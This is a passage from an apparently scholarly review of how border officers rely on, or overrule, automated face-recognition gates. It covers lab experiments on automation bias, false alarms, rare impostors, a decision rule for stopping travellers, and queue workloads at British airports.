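Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, distinguish misuse of an automated aid, where people rely on it too much and accept wrong verdicts, from disuse, where they rely on it too little and overrule right ones. At a border, either mistake can harm a genuine traveller or let in an impostor. The last column below shows how often the students in Fysh and Bindemann's Experiment 2 gave the corresponding wrong answer.

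| Traveller | Gate's verdict | Officer's mistake | Type | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Non-match | Accepts it and doubts a genuine traveller | Over-reliance | 34% |
| Impostor | Match | Accepts it and admits an impostor | Over-reliance | 52% |
| Genuine | Match | Overrules it and doubts a genuine traveller | Under-use | 15% |
| Impostor | Non-match | Overrules it and admits an impostor | Under-use | 30% |

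The same 30 people made all four mistakes in the same session, so it would be wrong to describe them as either trusting or distrusting the system.

Automation bias, strictly defined, is over-reliance on a system, so after a non-match at the gate it can lead to errors only with genuine travellers. An officer who dismisses a correct non-match and lets an impostor through has relied on the gate too little. In Britain, however, the referrals desk has a second face recognition system, and the officer may have deferred to that system if it declared a match.

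These names describe the outcome, not the person's reasoning. Someone who admits an impostor after a non-match may have studied the face carefully and got it wrong. The students missed 31 per cent of the mismatches when they were given no verdict, so poor face matching could account for nearly all of the 30 per cent in the last row.

### Sensitivity or criterion?

A label could make people worse at telling faces apart (lower sensitivity) or only readier to give one of the answers (a shifted criterion).

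Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether labels influence face comparisons, using 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces, leaving 343. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs on paper, using a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. One group saw no labels. The other two saw each pair labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a computer for one group and by a person for the other. Every pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so Howard and colleagues could compare answers to the same photographs under opposite labels.

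| Label | Matching pairs called "same" | Mismatches called "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A "same" label made people more likely to answer "same" for both matching and mismatched pairs, and a "different" label made them less likely to. The response criterion differed clearly between the two labels, but the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. With a "different" label, people accepted only four percentage points fewer matching pairs and two points fewer mismatched pairs than with no label. The margins of error for these two conditions overlap, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that the two labels have different effects than that a "different" label alone makes people stricter.

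Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of a full step on the seven-point scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces are the same. That applies to the middle of the scale, but averaged over all 12 pairs, answers moved by 0.39 of a step.

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that people might attend to the labels instead of the faces. Howard and colleagues reply that sensitivity would then have fallen, and it did not. Their result rules out widespread inattention, but not occasional copying. If people copied the label in 7 per cent of cases and otherwise judged as they would have without one, they would accept 72 per cent of matching pairs and 25 per cent of mismatches with a "same" label, and 65 and 18 per cent with a "different" label. These figures are within a point of the volunteers' actual rates, and the loss of sensitivity (about 0.1) would be too small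 for this experiment to detect.

The distinction matters when automation bias is used to explain what officers do. An officer whose criterion has shifted has looked at the face and given the gate's verdict some weight, which may be quite reasonable, while an officer who copies the verdict has not examined the face at all. On these numbers, it would be hard to tell a group that gave the verdict a little weight every time from a group that copied it one time in fourteen.

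Labels attributed to a person shifted the answers by almost exactly as much as labels attributed to a computer, although 18 per cent of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8 per cent said the same of computers. A monitoring officer who tells the referrals desk that a passenger "failed on the face" could have the same effect as a red light on the screen.

People seem to be more influenced by the system's verdict when part of the face is covered. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a replication of Howard and colleagues' experiment in which the bias was larger when the faces wore masks. This is consistent with people relying more on the verdict when they can see less of the face.

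### Working with an accurate system

The labels in these first experiments were wrong much more often than a modern algorithm is. Carragher and Hancock therefore simulated more accurate systems in five experiments with online volunteers in Britain, using between 38 and 53 people in each condition. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with a line reading "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". Half of the pairs were mismatches. The instructions were to correct the computer when it seemed wrong. Control groups judged both sets without help and did not improve.

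The verdicts came from a real algorithm, but it had classified every pair in the test correctly, so Carragher and Hancock reversed its verdict on a few pairs. In the first four experiments, they chose the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold.

| Experiment and system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
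| 1b, verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 2a, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 2b, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2b, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 3, wrong on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 3, wrong on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

An accurate system made people more accurate, but in every case they would have done better by accepting all its verdicts. In Experiment 1a, the aided participants got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got 2 wrong. At most 2 of their mistakes could have come from accepting a wrong verdict, so the other 12 or so must have come from overruling correct ones. They overruled these verdicts even though the researchers had told them the system's actual accuracy.

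Participants also accepted wrong verdicts. On the pairs that the system misjudged in Experiment 1a, accuracy was 5 points lower for matching pairs and 15 points lower for mismatches than it was without the system's help. These figures cover only four pairs of photographs.

Experiment 3 gives better evidence because Carragher and Hancock included more wrong verdicts and chose them deliberately. In one condition, the system erred only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly on their own. The researchers expected participants to catch these obvious errors, accept the other verdicts and so outperform the system. Participants did not outperform it, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the verdict was wrong.

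However, the system that was right only 54.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, did not change people's accuracy. This was true even in Experiment 2b, where the researchers told participants only that it would be right on "most" trials and gave no feedback. Participants apparently gave its verdicts little weight after noticing that they often conflicted with their own. Officers could presumably learn to discount an inaccurate gate's verdicts in the same way.

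Overruling such systems less often makes sense in this test, where "different" was right 41 times out of 42 in Experiment 1a, but it would be a serious mistake at the referrals desk. In the earlier illustration, an officer who accepted every non-match would turn away about 2,000 genuine travellers to stop 10 impostors. Overruling is nearly always correct at that desk, but it is difficult to do so without also overruling the few true non-matches.

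### Stated accuracy, rare mismatches and similarity ratings

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used real mistakes by an algorithm, FaceNet, instead of made-up ones. FaceNet was right on 92.9 per cent of the face pairs. All the faces were male, half from a Glasgow database and half from an Arab one.

In the first experiment, 94 people recruited through universities judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. They saw no verdicts in one block. In the other three they saw verdicts from the same algorithm, but believed these came from three different algorithms, one 95 per cent accurate, one 70 per cent accurate and one of unknown accuracy. People did significantly better than without help when they believed the accuracy was 95 per cent or did not know it, but not when they believed it was 70 per cent. The three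 conditions with verdicts did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that hiding a system's accuracy is better than disclosing it.

When shown the algorithm's verdicts, participants scored 19.3 points lower on pairs with wrong verdicts than on pairs with right ones. Kokje and colleagues interpret this as substantial over-reliance, but the verdicts may not explain the whole gap. The wrong verdicts were the algorithm's own mistakes, so they always fell on the same 14 pairs, and faces that confuse an algorithm tend to confuse people too. Carragher and Hancock's comparison better isolates the effect of the verdicts because they knew how people judged the same pairs without them.

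In the second experiment, 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent were mismatches. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people were more inclined to answer "same" when mismatches were rare. The 5 per cent block contained only two mismatches, so someone could miss both and still score 95 per cent by judging every other pair correctly. Only one of those two mismatches carried a wrong verdict, and the blocks used different faces, so the experiment cannot show whether rare impostors make people follow a gate's verdict more or less.

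In the third experiment, 75 people saw either the system's verdict alone or the verdict with a percentage showing how similar the two faces were. The percentage raised accuracy by 1.13 points and made people more certain of their answers, but it helped only when the verdict was right. Carragher and Hancock had found no significant benefit from a similarity score.

Even when they saw the algorithm's verdicts, participants did worse than it on average in all three experiments, but many individuals beat it. Of the 94 participants in the first experiment, 30 beat it without help, 30 when they believed it was 95 per cent accurate and 40 when they did not know its accuracy. The photographs in each pair were taken minutes apart, which made the task easier than comparing a traveller with an old passport photo.

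Trust explains some of the differences between people. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 160 online volunteers matched faces with help from a simulated system that was 95 per cent accurate. Volunteers who trusted automation more gained more from its help. Average accuracy rose from 82 to 91 per cent with help, and 15 people got every aided pair right. The people who equalled or beat the system had already been better at matching faces on their own.

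In that experiment, people who trusted the system also corrected fewer of its mistakes. The system gave each participant two wrong verdicts. The 130 people who had said they trusted it corrected an average of 1.06 of them, while the 30 who did not trust it corrected 1.33. With so few wrong verdicts and so few sceptics, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency that persuades its officers to trust the gates more should expect them to accept more of the gates' mistakes.

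### From photographs to travellers

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, but this is less of a weakness than it sounds because doing the job does not reliably make people good at matching faces. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people, with individual officers scoring from 57 to 95 per cent. In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) tested face-matching professionals and novices and found that both did worse when the system's advice was wrong. Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect, though years of working with one particular gate might change its size.

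The difference between photographs and live travellers is harder to judge. An officer at the referrals desk can speak to the traveller, and false non-matches with an obvious cause should be easier to resolve than the difficult pairs that researchers choose. A monitoring officer who sees only two images on a screen is closer to the participants' situation.

Simulated verdicts may make the errors too easy to catch, at least for false matches. Fysh and Bindemann, and Howard and colleagues, assigned wrong labels without regard to which pairs an algorithm would get wrong. The people a real gate falsely matches tend to be lookalikes, whom officers also find hard to tell apart.

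Participants faced no consequences for mistakes. Kokje and colleagues cite experiments without a decision aid in which people made fewer errors when errors had negative consequences, so officers may take more care than volunteers. Officers also have a queue in front of them, whereas Howard and colleagues and Carragher and Hancock set no time limit for each pair. Hurrying could make officers rely more on the system, as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports for its participants.

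For false non-matches, the most important difference between these experiments and the referrals desk is what people learn from experience. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's Experiment 3 first saw 140 pairs on which the label "different" was never wrong, and then followed wrong labels more than students who had been told to ignore the labels. Officers at the referrals desk learn the opposite about non-matches. None of these experiments gave people a long run of false non-matches and told them each time that the verdict had been wrong. Howard and colleagues suspect that staff may come to habitually explain away and overrule non-matches, but they did not test this.

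## Why would an operator treat a non-match as a machine error?

An officer who assumes that every non-match is the machine's mistake will almost always be right. In the earlier illustration, 199 of every 200 non-matches were false, and the officer may never find out about the one that was true. Officers therefore have good reason to expect an error and few chances to discover an exception. Long queues and the way agencies talk about non-matches may also encourage officers to assume an error.

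The claim that border officers think this way is inferred from experiments with students and volunteers, studies of alarms in other jobs, and statements by officials. *A Framework for Understanding Human Factors Issues in Border Control Automation* draws on field studies at border crossing points in six European countries, but it covers everything that affects border guards' performance rather than focusing on how they interpret a non-match.

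### What officers learn at the desk

Suppose an officer sees 20 travellers with a non-match in each shift, and one in 200 of them is an impostor. The officer will meet an impostor about once every ten shifts. The chance that 100 such travellers in a row include no impostor is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. An officer who recognises only 70 per cent of impostors, like Officer A in the earlier example, will catch one about every 14 shifts. Between catches, the officer will see hundreds of non-matches that appear to have an innocent cause, such as a hat, a lowered face or weight loss.

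Officers are also more likely to learn of a wrongful rejection than a wrongful acceptance. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues point out in *You shall not pass* (2020) that people who are wrongly rejected in an ID check can often produce other identification, which reveals the mistake. A checker who accepts someone using another person's ID will probably never see the impostor again, and so is unlikely to discover the mistake.

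This can make a careless officer look better than a careful one. Suppose two officers each handle 2,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors, all flagged as non-matches. The first admits everyone and never hears about the 10 mistakes. The second catches 7 impostors but also stops 200 genuine travellers, and hears about all 200. The second officer has been far more useful for security, but would remember being wrong nearly 30 times for every impostor caught.

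An agency can't tell officers the right answer after each decision. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that if anyone knew the truth about each traveller, the agency wouldn't need a human screener.

### The cry-wolf effect

Operators in many jobs work with alarms that are often false, and after many false alarms people respond slowly or stop responding. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance.

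At an e-gate, a non-match serves as the alarm, and a match as the absence of one. An officer who lets a traveller through after a non-match shows low compliance, while a monitoring officer who doesn't look at matched travellers shows high reliance. The same officer could easily dismiss the gate's non-matches while trusting its matches completely.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 events but also gave 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's alarm missed 32 of the 40.

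The false alarms impaired performance more than the misses did. Sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures was 3.03 with no alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms. Students with the false alarms also followed the target less well than those with the perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, presumably because the students kept checking the gauge for themselves.

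But these students still reported a failure after 93 per cent of true alarms, compared with 96 per cent in the group with the perfect alarm. Their sensitivity was low mainly because they also reported a failure after 35 per cent of false alarms. More than half of their alarms were true, so they had much more reason to respond than an officer at the referrals desk does.

Field evidence from air traffic control is mixed. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close, 47 per cent of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the aircraft themselves and did not depend on the alert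 to notice a problem.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, studied a system whose record was closer to an e-gate's. Experts judged 99.9 per cent of its conflict alerts false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73 per cent said the false alerts increased their workload, and 38 per cent said these alerts reduced their awareness of the situation. The survey shows that the controllers found the alerts a burden, but not that they missed real conflicts.

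Airport baggage screeners do a job more like a border officer's. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 professionals who searched X-ray images of bags with help from a simulated explosives detector. The detector found 75 per cent of the bombs, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct. The screeners rated their trust in it at only about 3 out of 7, but they followed its correct alarms far more often than its wrong ones and found between 90 and 93 per cent of the bombs. Evidently, people can use a machine's warnings well even when they have little trust in it.

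The screeners had two advantages over a border officer. Most of their alarms were true, and they could check each one by looking for a detonator, wires and a power source, which trained screeners recognise well. Hardly any non-match alarms at the border are true, and the officer has to check them by comparing unfamiliar faces, which people do badly. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more likely at the referrals desk than in any of these experiments, but the experiments can't show how large it would be there.

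### Do people miss impostors because impostors are rare?

Officers might miss impostors even without a machine, because impostors are rare. Psychologists have tested this by varying mismatch prevalence, the share of face pairs that show different people, and they disagree about the results.

Papesh and Goldinger (2014) asked people to compare a face with the photograph on an ID card. Participants missed nearly 50 per cent of mismatches when these made up 10 per cent of the pairs, but 25 per cent when they made up half, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Warning people after each error, telling them to take care and letting them reconsider did not solve the problem.

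Four years earlier, Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, had found no such effect. Their participants detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2 per cent or 50 per cent of the pairs. This held whether they could look at all the faces repeatedly or had limited time. The researchers concluded that the rarity of impostors does not impair an observer's ability to detect them at passport control.

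Weatherford and colleagues object to the 2010 study's choice of photographs. Each participant judged 49 pairs, of which either 24 or none were mismatches, and then a final mismatched pair, which the researchers used to compare the two groups. The two people in that final pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches. Participants who had seen 24 easy mismatches may have come to expect obvious differences and so missed a subtle one. That would have hidden any advantage from seeing mismatches more often.

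The studies also differed in feedback. Papesh and Goldinger told participants when they were wrong, so participants could work out that mismatches were rare. Bindemann and colleagues did not give feedback after each pair. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) tested the role of feedback directly in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* and found that mismatch prevalence affected answers only when participants received feedback after each pair.

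Weatherford and colleagues also varied both feedback and prevalence. In one experiment, 83 students compared portraits with student ID photographs, and 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the pairs were mismatches. Prevalence changed the students' criterion when they received feedback but had no significant effect without it. In a harder experiment, 85 other students compared the ID photographs with selfies. Their criterion shifted even without feedback, although accuracy did not change significantly. Each combination of prevalence and feedback had nine or ten students, so either result without feedback could easily be due to chance.

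People can also learn that mismatches are rare by being told. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, told 208 online volunteers that either 50 or 80 per cent of the pairs would be matches, and gave them no feedback. Those told 80 per cent were much more inclined to answer "same". In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, 841 people who knew they were in a low-prevalence condition also showed the expected effect.

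Rarity did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy in Baker and Bindemann's experiment, but this does not rule out harm. They measured accuracy on 40 pairs that everyone saw, half of them mismatches. People who become more inclined to answer "same" get more matches right and more mismatches wrong, and in a balanced test the two changes can cancel out. Officers A and B in the earlier example also had equal overall accuracy, although A admitted three times as many impostors.

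Feedback therefore explains much of the dispute, but it seems to matter only as one way for people to learn that mismatches are rare. Border officers know this from their training and daily work, so the studies in which participants knew it are the better guide to their behaviour. Kokje and colleagues point out that although Papesh and Goldinger disagree with Baker and Bindemann about accuracy, both pairs found this tendency to answer "same".

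Research on other rare targets supports this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in bags and tumours in medical images. When targets were rare, people became much readier to say there was no target, but their ability to tell whether one was present did not reliably change. The shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that researchers may have published striking results more readily.

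Caruso and colleagues warn that constant feedback may make the effect larger in the laboratory than in real work. For border officers, the effect could instead be larger in real work, because participants with full feedback at least learn about the mismatches they miss, while officers get feedback mostly about genuine travellers.

Once people start to favour "same", the bias is hard to reverse. Papesh and colleagues interrupted a long series of mostly matching pairs with a burst of frequent mismatches. In two of three experiments, the burst did not shift people's criterion back. In the third it helped slightly, but the bias had returned by the last quarter of the session.

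These experiments tested the effect of rarity without a machine result marking particular pairs as suspicious. A non-match puts the traveller in a riskier group, in which one person in 200 might be an impostor instead of one in 10,000. But one in 200 is still rarer than the mismatches in any of the face-matching experiments here, so an officer who takes the non-match fully into account should still expect the traveller to be the document's rightful holder.

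### A result that officials call "no information"

The system does not give a cause for a non-match, so the officer has to supply one, and officials have offered innocent ones. John Wagner, a senior official at US Customs and Border Protection, told a congressional committee that when the agency's system failed to match a traveller, it was a "no information" return. The Sociable's report on the hearing lists the causes he gave, which do not include impostors: the camera, the picture quality, the lighting, people's behaviour, the age of the photograph and the number of photographs in the gallery.

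Wagner was defending the system against the charge that it misidentified people, and in that context it was fair to distinguish failing to recognise travellers from mistaking them for someone else. But a non-match is still evidence of whether the traveller is the person in the record. Wagner's agency said its technology could match more than 97 per cent of travellers. If it matches 97 per cent of genuine travellers and hardly any impostors, a non-match multiplies the odds that the traveller is an impostor by about 33.

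He also told the committee that the agency was not seeing false matches. This is limited evidence, because the agency would learn of a false match only if something else exposed the impostor.

The British advice page mentioned earlier also gives only innocent reasons for a failed face check. It is uncertain whether such language changes how officers judge faces. Baker and Bindemann tested a related idea in two experiments, with 90 and 189 participants. Each participant chose between "same" and one of three alternatives, which were "different", "not same" and "proceed to next trial". The researchers expected the last two to make people more willing to answer "same", but the wording made no detectable difference to accuracy, sensitivity, criterion or speed.

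This suggests that renaming the buttons on an officer's screen would achieve little. Official explanations could still have an effect, because they also tell officers how likely an impostor is. In the third experiment, that kind of information changed people's answers considerably.

### Queues, tiredness and passports

A busy officer has reason to prefer machine error as the explanation for a non-match, because the traveller can then leave in a few seconds. An officer who suspects an impostor has to ask questions, perhaps call a colleague, and keep everyone else waiting.

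According to *Understanding face matching*, time pressure, lack of sleep and seeing one of the faces inside a passport-style frame all make people worse at spotting mismatches in particular. In long sessions, people miss more mismatches as time goes on but remain about as good at recognising matches. Baker and Bindemann cite further studies in which people were more inclined to answer "same" in airport settings than in ordinary laboratory tests, perhaps because they assumed that somebody presenting a passport at an airport probably owns it.

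An officer at the end of a night shift could therefore admit an impostor without forming any opinion about the machine. Afterwards it would be difficult to tell whether the officer had dismissed the non-match or had carefully compared the faces and thought they matched.

Time pressure could also have the opposite effect. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people who had to hurry relied more on the system's result. After a non-match, this would make them more likely to doubt the traveller, while their general tendency under pressure would be to accept the traveller. None of these studies ran the relevant experiment, which would hurry people who had just seen a long run of false non-matches.

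### When dismissing a non-match is rational

Officers who expect a non-match to be false may be weighing the evidence correctly rather than making a psychological error. Whether they should stop a traveller depends on how likely an impostor is, what they see in the traveller's face and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the chance that a traveller with a non-match is an impostor, before the officer compares the traveller's face with the photograph. The evidence ratio, L, is how many times more likely the officer would be to see this degree of difference if the face and the photograph belonged to different people than if they belonged to the same person. After the comparison, the odds that the traveller is an impostor are L × p/(1 − p).

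Admitting the traveller is a mistake if he is an impostor, and stopping him is a mistake if he is genuine. Stopping him has the lower expected cost when:

L > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed impostor)

With p at 0.5 per cent, the first factor on the right-hand side is 199. If missing an impostor is as bad as needlessly stopping a genuine traveller, the officer should stop the traveller only if what he sees is about 200 times as likely with an impostor as with a genuine traveller. If missing an impostor is 100 times as bad, a ratio of about 2 is enough.

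People comparing faces rarely reach an evidence ratio near 200. Without labels, the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment answered "different" for 81 per cent of mismatches and 30 per cent of matches, a ratio of 2.7. For Officer A, who doubts 70 per cent of impostors and 10 per cent of genuine travellers, the ratio is 7. After a non-match, A's doubt raises the chance that the traveller is an impostor from 0.5 to about 3.4 per cent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, A should let the traveller through even though the gate result and his own comparison both suggest an impostor.

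The table applies the rule to 2,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors whom the gate did not match. It assumes that the officer compares faces as well as A and B do (a d′ of 1.8), uses the best criterion for each weighting of errors, and judges the face independently of the gate's result.

| Cost of a missed impostor, in needless stops | Evidence ratio needed | Genuine travellers stopped | Impostors admitted |
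|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | Fewer than 1 | Nearly 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 600 | 1 |

The third row describes Officer A and the fourth Officer B. Both might be doing their jobs well, but B would be treating a missed impostor as four times as serious as A would. The required ratio in the fourth row is below 1, so B should stop some travellers who look slightly more like the photograph than not.

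People respond to the consequences of errors roughly as the rule recommends. In *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, Baker, Mondloch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became readier to answer "same" when most pairs were matches, and readier to answer "different" when missing a mismatch was heavily penalised. People who were worse at comparing faces shifted further in both cases. This is sensible because someone who learns little from comparing faces should rely more on other considerations.

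Baker and colleagues also report that each person's criterion is fairly stable over time and across different face-matching tests. Two officers with the same experience of non-matches may therefore treat them differently for reasons unrelated to the gate.

The rule gives officers a good reason to admit most travellers after a non-match, but a much weaker excuse for not looking at them. Suppose again that a missed impostor is as bad as 100 needless stops. Admitting all 2,010 people without looking lets in all 10 impostors, which is as bad as 1,000 needless stops. Examining everyone as A does leads to 200 needless stops and three missed impostors, which together are as bad as 500 needless stops. The examination therefore saves the equivalent of about a quarter of a needless stop per traveller, and is worthwhile if examining a traveller is less of a burden than that. If the two mistakes were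 equally bad, looking would save almost nothing.

The answer also depends on how the officer stops the traveller. Asking someone where he was born takes a few seconds, but sending him to another room for an hour may make him miss a connection. Officers rarely have to choose between admitting and detaining someone on the basis of a single look. An officer who is unsure can ask the question first and send only travellers who give a strange answer to the other room.

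An officer who follows the rule can still go wrong by weighing the wrong consequences. A needless stop immediately causes an argument and a longer queue, which the officer has to deal with. A missed impostor mostly harms other people, and the officer may never hear about it if nobody discovers the impostor. Treating a non-match as a machine error may therefore be rational for the officer but bad policy for the agency.

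The officer can also underestimate p, because he bases his estimate on the impostors that he and his colleagues have caught. Suppose he believes that one non-match in 2,000 is an impostor when it is really one in 200. Even if he agrees with the agency that a missed impostor is as bad as 100 needless stops, he will require an evidence ratio of 20 instead of 2. He will then admit about 8 of the 10 impostors instead of 3, and because he catches only two, his estimate will look reasonable.

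## What do many false non-matches do to an officer's workload?

Every false non-match takes up time that an officer could spend on another traveller. Suppose 1,200 genuine travellers an hour use a bank of gates, and an officer spends two minutes on each one the gates fail to match. The table shows how much work this creates. The last column gives the longest average check that one officer working alone at the desk could make without falling steadily behind.

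| FNMR | False non-matches per hour | Officers kept busy | Longest average check by one officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 0.4 | 5 minutes |
| 2% | 24 | 0.8 | 2½ minutes |
| 5% | 60 | 2 | 1 minute |
| 10% | 120 | 4 | 30 seconds |

Even at 10 per cent, the gates save a great deal of work. If officers checked all 1,200 travellers and took a minute over each, they would need 20 desks. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) reports that when the UK opened its gates to seven more nationalities in April 2019, queues exceeded their time limits half as often in the following week as in the same week of 2018. An agency can therefore gain a lot from its gates even while the referrals desk gets busier.

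The desk also deals with travellers the gates reject for other reasons. An internal Home Office dashboard suggested a target of less than 8 per cent for all referrals. At 8 per cent, 96 of the 1,200 travellers would go to the desk each hour and keep 3.2 officers busy. If three-quarters had failed the face check, the highest share mentioned in British procedures, the other 24 would take up 0.8 of an officer's time.

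A better algorithm would remove only part of this work. The Home Office was planning an upgrade that it expected to reject fewer than 0.1 per cent of genuine travellers, or about one an hour in this example, but the desk would still have the other 24 referrals. Neal took the 0.1 per cent figure from a planning document, not from measurements at working gates.

### Why a small increase can cause a long queue

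Travellers don't reach the desk at even intervals, so an officer who has enough time on average can still have several people waiting. The simplest queueing model assumes one desk, random arrivals, and checks whose lengths vary randomly around an average. If λ travellers arrive per hour and the officer can deal with μ per hour, the mean wait in hours is:

W = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

An officer who takes two minutes per traveller can handle 30 an hour. With an FNMR of 2 per cent, 24 travellers arrive each hour and the mean wait is 24/(30 × 6) hours, or 8 minutes. With an FNMR of 2.25 per cent, 27 arrive and the mean wait is 27/(30 × 3) hours, or 18 minutes. Just three extra travellers an hour halve the officer's spare capacity, from six an hour to three.

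| FNMR | Travellers reaching the desk per hour | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 1.3 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| 2% | 24 | 8 minutes | 3 |
| 2.25% | 27 | 18 minutes | 8 |
| 2.4% | 28.8 | 48 minutes | 23 |
| 2.5% | 30 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A second officer would cut the 18-minute wait to about half a minute. An officer working alone can shorten the queue only by dealing with people faster. At an FNMR of 2 per cent, spending 15 seconds less on each traveller cuts the mean wait from 8 minutes to 4, while spending 15 seconds more raises it to 20. An officer who asks everyone one more question will soon see the queue grow, so even an officer who takes non-matches seriously has a reason to hurry.

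The formula gives long-run averages, but at 27 travellers an hour the queue would need many hours to settle around its average length, and few airports stay equally busy for that long. The formula also doesn't account for passengers coming off a plane together. Suppose one flight an hour brings 180 people to the gates and 5 per cent of them get a false non-match. The formula predicts a mean wait of less than a minute for these nine people. If they all reach the desk at about the same time, they will wait 8 minutes on average, and the last will wait 16.

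Official waiting times may not include this second queue. The British target Neal quotes is for 95 per cent of European passengers to reach an officer or a gate within 25 minutes of joining the immigration queue. On that wording, a passenger who reaches the gate in 20 minutes and then waits another 20 at the referrals desk counts as within the target. The average wait for the gates was about six minutes at the ports that had figures, but those ports did not include Heathrow, and several other airports had large gaps in their data.

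### What inspectors found at British airports

In 2016, Border Force expected air passenger numbers to grow by 5 per cent a year and its own workforce to shrink by 11 per cent by 2020. That would have meant over a third more passengers per officer after four years, and the gates were supposed to handle the extra work.

Neal's first inspection, in 2020–21, relied mostly on video interviews with staff because inspectors could hardly visit airports during the pandemic. For the second, inspectors spent a day in May 2023 at each of Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted, watching officers work.

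British procedures advise monitoring officers to work for no more than 30 minutes without a break while passengers are coming through, and set an upper limit of one hour. In the first inspection, officers said they often worked much longer. One had done up to three hours, another thought three or four hours was fine, and a third found it hard to concentrate after two. The Home Office agreed to enforce the one-hour limit, reissued its instructions and considered the matter closed. But Neal reported that in 2023 monitoring officers at Stansted worked for an hour and 45 minutes, and one at Luton had been at the screen for almost two hours. Luton was so busy that managers often gave other work to the officer who was due to take over.

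The referrals desks were busy too, with up to four officers at Luton and six at Stansted. Much of their work came from the outdated immigration records mentioned earlier, because officers had to question each affected passenger and often detain them briefly. At Luton, the same desks also served aircrew, airport staff and passengers who needed special assistance. Officers therefore had to divide their attention between travellers with false non-matches and people who were there for other reasons.

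Inspectors at Heathrow saw referrals desks left empty "for a significant period of time", but the same report states that a referrals officer was always in post at all three airports. The report does not explain the discrepancy, though the statements could both be true if some desks were empty while others were staffed.

In the first inspection, referrals officers said they regularly used the second face recognition system at their desks. In 2023, inspectors saw no one use it at any of the three airports. Neal was surprised by this, but suggests it was because so many referrals had nothing to do with the face. The difference between the two findings is a reason to be cautious about officers' descriptions of their own routines, although inspectors observed each airport for only one day.

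Border Force recommends at least two roving officers when more than ten gates are open. Inspectors saw only one at each airport, even when Stansted had 30 gates open, and staff there said there was sometimes none. The officers on duty spent much of their time managing the queue and answering questions. Three monitoring officers at Stansted shared one radio and the referrals officers had none, which probably made it harder to warn the desk about a particular passenger.

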